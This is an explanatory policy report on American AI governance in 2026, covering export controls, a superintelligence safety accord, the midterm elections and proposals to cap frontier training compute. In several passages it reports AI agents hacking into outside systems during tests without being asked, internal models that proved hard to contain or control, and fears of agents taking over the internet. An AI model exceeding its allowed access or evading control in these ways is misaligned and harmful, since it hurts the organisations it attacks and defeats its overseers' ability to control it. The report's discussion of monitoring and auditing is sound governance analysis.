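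Anthropic disabled access to both models. It probably had little choice, since a company that serves customers over the internet can't easily check everyone's nationality. Mayer Brown called the government's use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. Biden's withdrawn rule would have covered parameters, but Lutnick's letter also covered people who merely typed questions into the model. He imposed these controls on one company without publishing a rule. He also stopped foreigners from using some of the best American models, which is the opposite of getting the world to run on American technology.

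Two weeks later Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and to its own foreign staff. By then the company had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In the same week officials pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, PYMNTS reported. Hostility to Anthropic may have played a part in the first letter, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company and many of Trump's supporters disliked it. But hostility can't be the whole explanation, because officials also pressed OpenAI, whose president was one of Trump's largest donors.

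According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives at frontier companies then complained that this improvised control did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. They had a good case, since Biden's order asked for reports, whereas Lutnick's letter took two products off the market. A company can plan around a written rule or challenge it in court, but in June 2026 nobody outside government knew what would trigger the next letter. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) observed that companies had to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy.

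But people in the industry had also helped to cause the problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that dropping the order would leave the government to set terms case by case, and Lutnick wrote his letter 17 days later. Companies that asked for rules were also not necessarily asking for strict ones. *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news story on Senator Elizabeth Warren's website, reports that companies stepped up their lobbying against state and local laws barely a day after Trump signed the order. Anthropic went further than most, and EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes it as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

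In August the administration finished the review framework that the June order called for, showed it to a handful of companies and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported some of its contents, based on sources, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model. Most proposals for regulation had ignored internal use.

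Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the voluntary American review. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though the review could hardly have covered those. American open-weight developers were unsure whether to welcome the exemption, because customers might prefer models with government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable safety rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies can read it. The secrecy was the only feature that both could criticize. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also described it as licensing in practice.

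### The accord of 29 September

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Amodei had earlier asked for regulation without limits on the pace of development, but by September he was calling for a slowdown. Trump refused, saying on 29 September that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and that America was "leading by a lot." China's president, Xi Jinping, had visited Washington the week before, and the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said he hadn't wanted to do even that, because America was ahead.

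President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." His advisers had previously dismissed AGI as a distraction. The new term now covers systems such as a chatbot that helps people apply for passports.

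Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and prevent it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor who checks them independently
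- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding." Its text states that laws "may make sense" later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories disagreed about its purpose. Amodei called it "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took Sacks to mean that the job was done.

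The promises in the 2026 accord weren't very new. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had promised the Biden administration security tests, partly by independent experts, and eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House (2023). O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that nobody had said who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The 2026 accord adds the board committee, which gives some directors a specific duty to ask questions. OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives reason to doubt that directors would go far against a chief executive whom investors support.

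Trump appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the task force told companies to disclose incidents. On 3 December it agreed on dates with the six companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

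| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls and try to have independent directors meet to check compliance |

The dates make it easier to check whether a company has taken the first steps it promised, but not whether it has kept the rest of its word. No deadline applies to the audit itself, so a company can hire an auditor in December and satisfy the accord even if the auditor never finishes. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the dates carries no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive customers, so Ferguson might have some power over a signatory that broke a public promise.

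### The testing centre

The government itself has little capacity to check the companies' work. Its testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the change of vocabulary, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That budget is also less than half of what the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the job permanently since.

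The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the centre's officials were told in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior staff would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

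A better-funded centre would find more problems, but the White House could still stop it from disclosing them. Publishing the centre's findings would be the simplest safeguard, because outsiders could then compare them with the companies' claims. The British institute also depends on a government that wants AI investment, but it publishes many of its results.

### Did the safety camp change officials' minds?

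The timing suggests that concern about hacking, rather than fear of catastrophe, led Trump's officials to reconsider testing models before release. People who fear catastrophe had argued for such testing for years, and the officials had mocked the idea, but they reconsidered within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The June order also calls for measuring only cyber abilities and gives the main decision to an intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, meaning making models behave well, to protecting systems from attack. Lutnick's stated fear was that foreign spies would use a model, not that a model would escape control. Somebody also described the May draft as a doomer project, and that was a reason to drop it.

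The safety camp still mattered, partly because it had helped develop the methods officials used, including the voluntary testing agreements that began under Biden. Anthropic, a safety-minded company, also tested Mythos for dangerous abilities, announced what it found and held the model back. If a company less worried about safety had built the model first, officials might have learned of those abilities from an attack.

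By September the two explanations were harder to separate. AI agents had broken into companies' systems without being asked to, the kind of event doomers had predicted, and the accord therefore mentions alignment and unintended access. Officials changed their minds mostly because of these events, but they came to accept something the safety camp had been saying.

Politics was also a factor. The Week also attributes the change in May to other countries having begun to write their own AI rules and to Sacks having lost his White House post in March. Days before the cancelled signing in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of Trump's populist supporters asked him to make testing mandatory. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

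The way officials used their new powers best fits the cyber explanation. Three days after the June order, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to agency staff. Officials wanted to use the models early and keep them from rivals. Officials left the companies free to train more powerful models as fast as they liked.

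## The 2026 midterm elections

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, five weeks after Trump signed his accord with six AI companies, Democrats took both houses of Congress from the Republicans. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation of AI, lost most of the close races it spent money on. Voters objected mainly to electricity bills, lost jobs and the power of technology companies, not to the risk of extinction, so people who concluded that the doomers had won gave them too much credit.

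### Two networks with opposite demands

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network wants a single national standard that would preempt state laws.

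Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and wants binding safety rules for frontier companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Gage reports that Anthropic itself gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes, however, that the company barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections. Such gifts can still help indirectly by paying for other work, which leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

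Each network has separate super PACs to support Democrats and Republicans. Two other groups, which Gage classifies as AI Populists, mainly attacked candidates. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together gets money from Democratic donors.

### How much they spent

Published totals range from $50 million to $250 million because they count different things. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the highest total, about $170 million of which is cryptocurrency money. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives one of the lower totals, which excludes spending by nonprofits.

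| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Gage | AI super PACs' federally reported spending up to 6 November | $72.3 million |
| Sledge | The two networks' spending in primaries | $50.7 million |
| Rouhandeh | Direct spending on candidates by late October | $29 million by pro-AI groups, $21 million by sceptical ones |

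The sources disagree about which side spent more. Gage counts $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups, while Rouhandeh has the industry's side ahead. Spending on one candidate, Alex Bores, probably explains the difference. Public First spent about $15 million on him, but Rouhandeh names only two candidates who received more than $1 million in support from sceptical groups, and Bores isn't one of them.

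These totals exclude state elections, where super PACs on both sides also spent money, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores, a New York assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42% of everything they spent in primaries. Sataua gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him.

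Bores lost despite having more AI money on his side. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated its target but didn't replace him with an opponent of regulation. It may still have frightened other legislators, which was one of its aims. The race attracted more than $40 million in outside money, so AI groups were far from the only influence on it.

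After June the networks became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat, so a donor who wants influence has good reason to spend early.

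### The close races in November

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The table shows seven of the more competitive contests in which at least one network had spent money, in some cases only during the primary.

| Race | Leading the Future's candidate | Public First's candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | None | Annie Andrews (D) |
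| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | None | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | None | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | None | Manny Rutinel (D) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None | Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None | Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

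Gage counts only the first three of Leading the Future's races as competitive, and it lost all three. This count is a little harsh, because Florida could reasonably be a fourth. Moskowitz won there by about 5 points in early counts, a smaller margin than Flint lost by. White also reports that the network spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on her primary, which she won.

South Carolina was the most embarrassing loss. The network spent $3.2 million on Graham according to federal records, or as much as $4.8 million according to press reports. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat in a very Republican state.

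Public First's results split by party. Besides Rutinel, its winning Democrats included Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047. Four of its Republicans lost, and only Ricketts, who faced an independent, won. The Republican losses are a setback for a network that wants both parties to take up AI safety.

Democrats won all six races in the table in which a Democrat ran, regardless of which network was involved. In Florida, the clearest case, Public First spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican, but the industry's candidate, a Democrat, won. Party predicts these results much better than a candidate's position on AI does.

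The populists' record has the same problem. Gage credits their two groups with defeating 11 targets out of 11, counting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of the Democratic wave.

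### The votes against data centers

The local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were answering a question about data centers rather than choosing a party. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost half of the measures were in Ohio, where a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won every one, several with at least 70% of the vote, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. (Ruddock counts votes in 13 states, not 10.)

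The measures varied in strength. According to Semafor, quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data center companies that want tax breaks.

The 40-out-of-41 result probably exaggerates how unpopular data centers are in an average town, since ballot measures tend to come up where residents have already organised against a project. But opposition is also broad in polls, which don't have this selection bias. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose data centers in their area, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters said the same in exit polls.

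### How local votes can limit scaling

A company that wants to train a larger model needs a data center, which requires land with the right zoning, a very large supply of electricity and often a tax break. In the United States, towns and states make most of these decisions. If a town bans data centers in its charter, its council can't approve one later, even if a developer makes a better offer.

States have other ways to slow construction. In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, giving them control of it for the first time since 1996. Such a commission can make data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need, instead of spreading the cost across all customers' bills. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Maine's, Hannah Pingree, have called for a pause in construction. Gina Hinojosa,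 who won in Texas, had urged her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes Texas, Ohio and Georgia as data center hot spots, and all three elected Democratic governors who had taken a hard line on them.

The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws does little to limit state and local powers over land and electricity. Even if Congress preempted every state law on AI models, states and towns would keep those powers unless Congress took them over too.

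Forty towns alone can't stop the build-out, because the country has tens of thousands of local governments and a developer can try another one. Delay is a more realistic threat. If a company's computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the pace Aschenbrenner gave for frontier training runs, and every new site opens six months late, the company will have about 56% (10^−0.25) of the compute it would otherwise have. The November votes alone won't cause nearly that much delay, but pauses across Texas and Georgia might come closer. Companies could also build more in other countries, such as India, which has a tax holiday for data centers.

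Local limits are also a blunt way to restrain frontier AI, because they could slow the spread of existing models as well as scaling.

### Did AI decide the election?

Democrats won at least seven Republican Senate seats, including their first Senate victory in Kansas since 1932, and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). CBS News' *Leading Dem on midterms aftermath* (2026) calls the result one of the biggest rebukes of the Republican Party since Watergate. A swing that large would have defeated many of the industry's Republican candidates whatever their views on AI.

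AI may have added to the wave, though. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Such answers led to headlines like Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar argument. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a separate exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, but that poll was conducted for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an obvious interest in the finding.

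The 56% figure doesn't show that AI changed the result. To show that, a pollster would need to find people who switched parties because of AI. Someone who calls AI a major factor may say the same about grocery prices, and would perhaps have voted for a Democrat anyway. Ruddock lists affordability, corruption and the conduct of immigration agents among voters' other urgent concerns, and Andrews put data centers in a list with living costs, a war and health care.

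Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the television and digital ads from Leading the Future and Public First mostly avoided AI. The groups' wins and losses are therefore very weak evidence of how voters respond to arguments for or against regulation. Other campaigns did discuss AI, and Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran ads against technology companies or data centers.

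### What the industry's side says

Leading the Future says it is "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 will "show who actually cares." It has a little over $20 million left. It can also point out that Bores lost and that many lawmakers it supported in safe seats will be in the next Congress and may remember its help.

In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) questions such success rates, showing that spending on near-certain winners inflates them. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sam Altman conceded before the election that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though his company's president was one of the largest donors.

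The industry's bigger problem may be that candidates' opponents now use its support against them. A super PAC gets much of its power from politicians' fear that it will spend against them, but after South Carolina, some will also worry that its support could hurt them.

### Did the doomers win?

People who fear an AI catastrophe gained allies. Wiener will be in Congress, and so will Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, who wants to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. El-Sayed's victory comes closest to supporting the claim that doomers won, but he tied AI explicitly to jobs and affordability, so it doesn't show that Michigan voted for a ban. Rutinel is an even weaker example, because the Colorado AI law he sponsored is mainly about discrimination.

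*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' reasons for opposing data centers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) cites utility costs and pollution. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented seeing billions go to data centers while their schools closed. None of these complaints depends on a forecast about AGI, and someone who thinks AI is overhyped could share all of them.

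Many Americans are also uneasy about AI itself. In a September CNN poll, more than 75% expressed fears or concerns about its growth, and a majority told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing it down would be good. Extinction is presumably one of those fears, but the published percentages don't separate it from unemployment, fraud or harm to children.

The populists have a better claim to victory than the doomers do. They campaigned openly on who controls AI and who pays for it, the same issues voters complained about. The safety camp's best-funded network lost its most expensive race, and most of its Republican candidates were defeated. It called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," which fairly describes how Leading the Future did. But Anthropic, the network's most important backer, needs new data centers as much as OpenAI does.

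The new Democratic majority doesn't have a common AI policy either. Franzen finds no single mandate on AI among winners as different as those in Kansas and Michigan. Democrats can investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies and block Trump's nominees, but he can still veto their bills.

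## Proposals to slow frontier training in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, several groups proposed that AI companies spend less computing power on developing more capable models and more on running existing ones. These plans connect the two disputes about AI strategy, because they would restrain frontier development by pushing companies towards applications. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy research group, would give companies incentives to move chips and staff into inference and new applications if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, wants companies to start this shift sooner and has worked out how outsiders could check that they are making it.

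### How pacing reached the centre of the debate

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but didn't call for an immediate one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they wanted Washington involved because no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

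That summer, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, which made the request more urgent. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81", Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

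Amodei published his own call for a slowdown on 12 September, days after an employee quit over safety, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the summer's worst incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. That forecast is his judgment and isn't derived from measurements.

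He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
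- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic can take the first step alone, but evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. The second step needs competitors to cooperate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, giving Amodei the beginnings of a coalition among companies that usually attack one another.

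Antitrust law was the immediate obstacle, because competitors that agree to hold back their products can be breaking the law even if their motive is safety. David Sacks, who had left the White House, answered Amodei the next day. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the companies to slow down if they liked but to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted them held in check by product liability rather than government approval. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, and that the administration likewise objected.

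Sacks's answer doesn't solve the problem Axios described, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors. Liability, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, would come only after the damage.

Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's comment that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

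Others doubted the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions, but this is a stronger argument against letting the companies write the rules than against having rules.

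### Dissent inside the laboratories

More resignations followed. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Following his advice would make pacing harder to enforce, since auditors will depend partly on employees who notice violations and are willing to report them.

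By the end of November, AI was also writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing an increasing share of their research. This supports Amodei's first reason, but the share of work that AI does isn't the same as the speed-up in research. If AI does half the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, a project takes 55% as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work instead, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Fist and colleagues had concluded in August that it was unclear how much automation would accelerate capabilities, and that some preparation was justified anyway.

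The Axios article "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" reported on 24 November that many staff at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

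The dissenting employees therefore want different things. A slower release schedule would satisfy only some of them, because the companies could keep training.

### What the AI Futures Project would cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in mid-November, is the AI Futures Project's most concrete plan. Each company would regularly disclose how it uses its computing power, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. The company would then limit the share it uses for capabilities research, meaning any work that makes models more capable. This includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, training new models and running existing models to help with these tasks.

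The plan gives the example of a company that devotes about two-thirds of its computing power to capabilities, and shows how the company might divide that power under a cap.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
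| Research with little effect on capabilities, such as some safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

To tell research from serving customers, the company would log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would include its owner, the code and data it uses, and any AI agents it starts. For a customer's request, it would include the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange feeds into training. The company would convert different kinds of chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. So would customer conversations that the company trains on, because otherwise it could collect training data and count the work as customer service.

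In the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies make a disclosure every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects they had classed as something other than capabilities research. These projects would be chosen at random, so a company couldn't show only its most innocent ones. They want companies to put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in their financial reports, where false statements have more serious consequences.

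*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every pacing plan needs verified accounting of how companies allocate compute. If a law delayed only large training runs, a company could start one on chips that auditors didn't know about. Even if the company obeyed, its researchers could keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and capabilities would jump once training resumed. Lifland calls this a software overhang.

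The plan grew out of AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested in August that the government require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. This neatly avoids asking an auditor to decide what counts as safety research. But companies might also keep their most relevant safety experiments out of this share, because publishing them could reveal how their best models work.

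### An invented company under a 15% cap

Suppose a company has one million identical chips and must reduce capabilities research to 15% of its computing power. These numbers are invented.

| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 600,000 | 150,000 |
| Serving customers | 250,000 | 600,000 |
| Safety research | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 40,000 | 60,000 |
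| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

A training run that would have used all the research chips for three months now takes a year and leaves no chips for experiments. The company can still train a better model, but it has to choose its projects much more carefully.

The company also has 350,000 more chips to serve customers with. Before the cap, it earned $3 an hour from each chip serving customers, or about $6.6 billion a year in total. If it has to cut its price by 40% to fill the extra capacity, its revenue still rises to about $9.5 billion. Revenue falls only if the price drops by more than 58%. So a cap doesn't necessarily hurt a company's finances, at least while its existing models remain competitive.

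Now suppose the company trains on conversations that used 50,000 of its customer chips. The auditor counts those chips towards the cap, leaving only 100,000 for the researchers.

### How much time would a cap buy?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They think that delay most likely isn't enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to prepare a more lasting arrangement. One candidate is the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail.

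Their plan would probably delay progress more than slow its long-run rate. Like California's proposed cap, it limits the share of chips a company can use for research, so research can still grow as the company buys more chips. If the invented company's stock of chips doubles every year, it has as many research chips after two years as it started with. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer some support for this reasoning. They derive that METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. On that view, growth returns to its old rate after the initial drop unless the regulator keeps lowering the cap. However, their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which is one of the dangers the cap is supposed to address.

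The AI Futures Project recognised a related weakness in August. A fixed cap gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, but time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. One alternative is a deployment lag, which would require a company to wait at least, for example, nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. The more AI speeds up research, the more effect a lag would have, so people who doubt that the speed-up will be large have less reason to oppose it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

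Where the freed computing power goes also matters. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, companies move 46% of their computing power out of capabilities work, but only 7% goes to the category that includes safety research. Most of the rest goes to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a regulator who wants more safety research and can take chips from customers, capabilities research or both. When the risk of catastrophe at full speed was 75%, taking chips from customers early reduced it to 51%. The best of the tested rules that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

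This result counts against the hope that serving more customers will make AI safer. It partly reflects Gan's assumption that the regulator must also meet a deadline for every new capability, which limits how much a slowdown can achieve. But it suggests that a cap helps much less if companies don't use the extra time for safety work.

### What three proposals in Congress would do about pace

Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) compares three federal proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how directly they would let the government limit capability growth.

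| Proposal | Effect on pace |
|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Indirect: the government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Indirect: a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Direct: the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

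Requiring approval before release can delay a company's revenue, and a company that expects a refusal may decide not to train a model. But the approval rule wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with that problem. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies, much as Amodei proposed doing with independent evaluators, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

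The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it passed into law in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project's staff want strong limits in place by the time AI fully automates coding, for which their median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. The act would also need the signature of a president who has promised never to stifle AI's growth, or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could still adopt its proposed cap on research.

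### Would rivals and China carry on?

The usual objection to pacing is that an American slowdown would give China the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn much from American models and algorithms, so they would slow down too. In August it put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. American companies could speed up again if China came too close, and they could use the extra time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise erase their lead.

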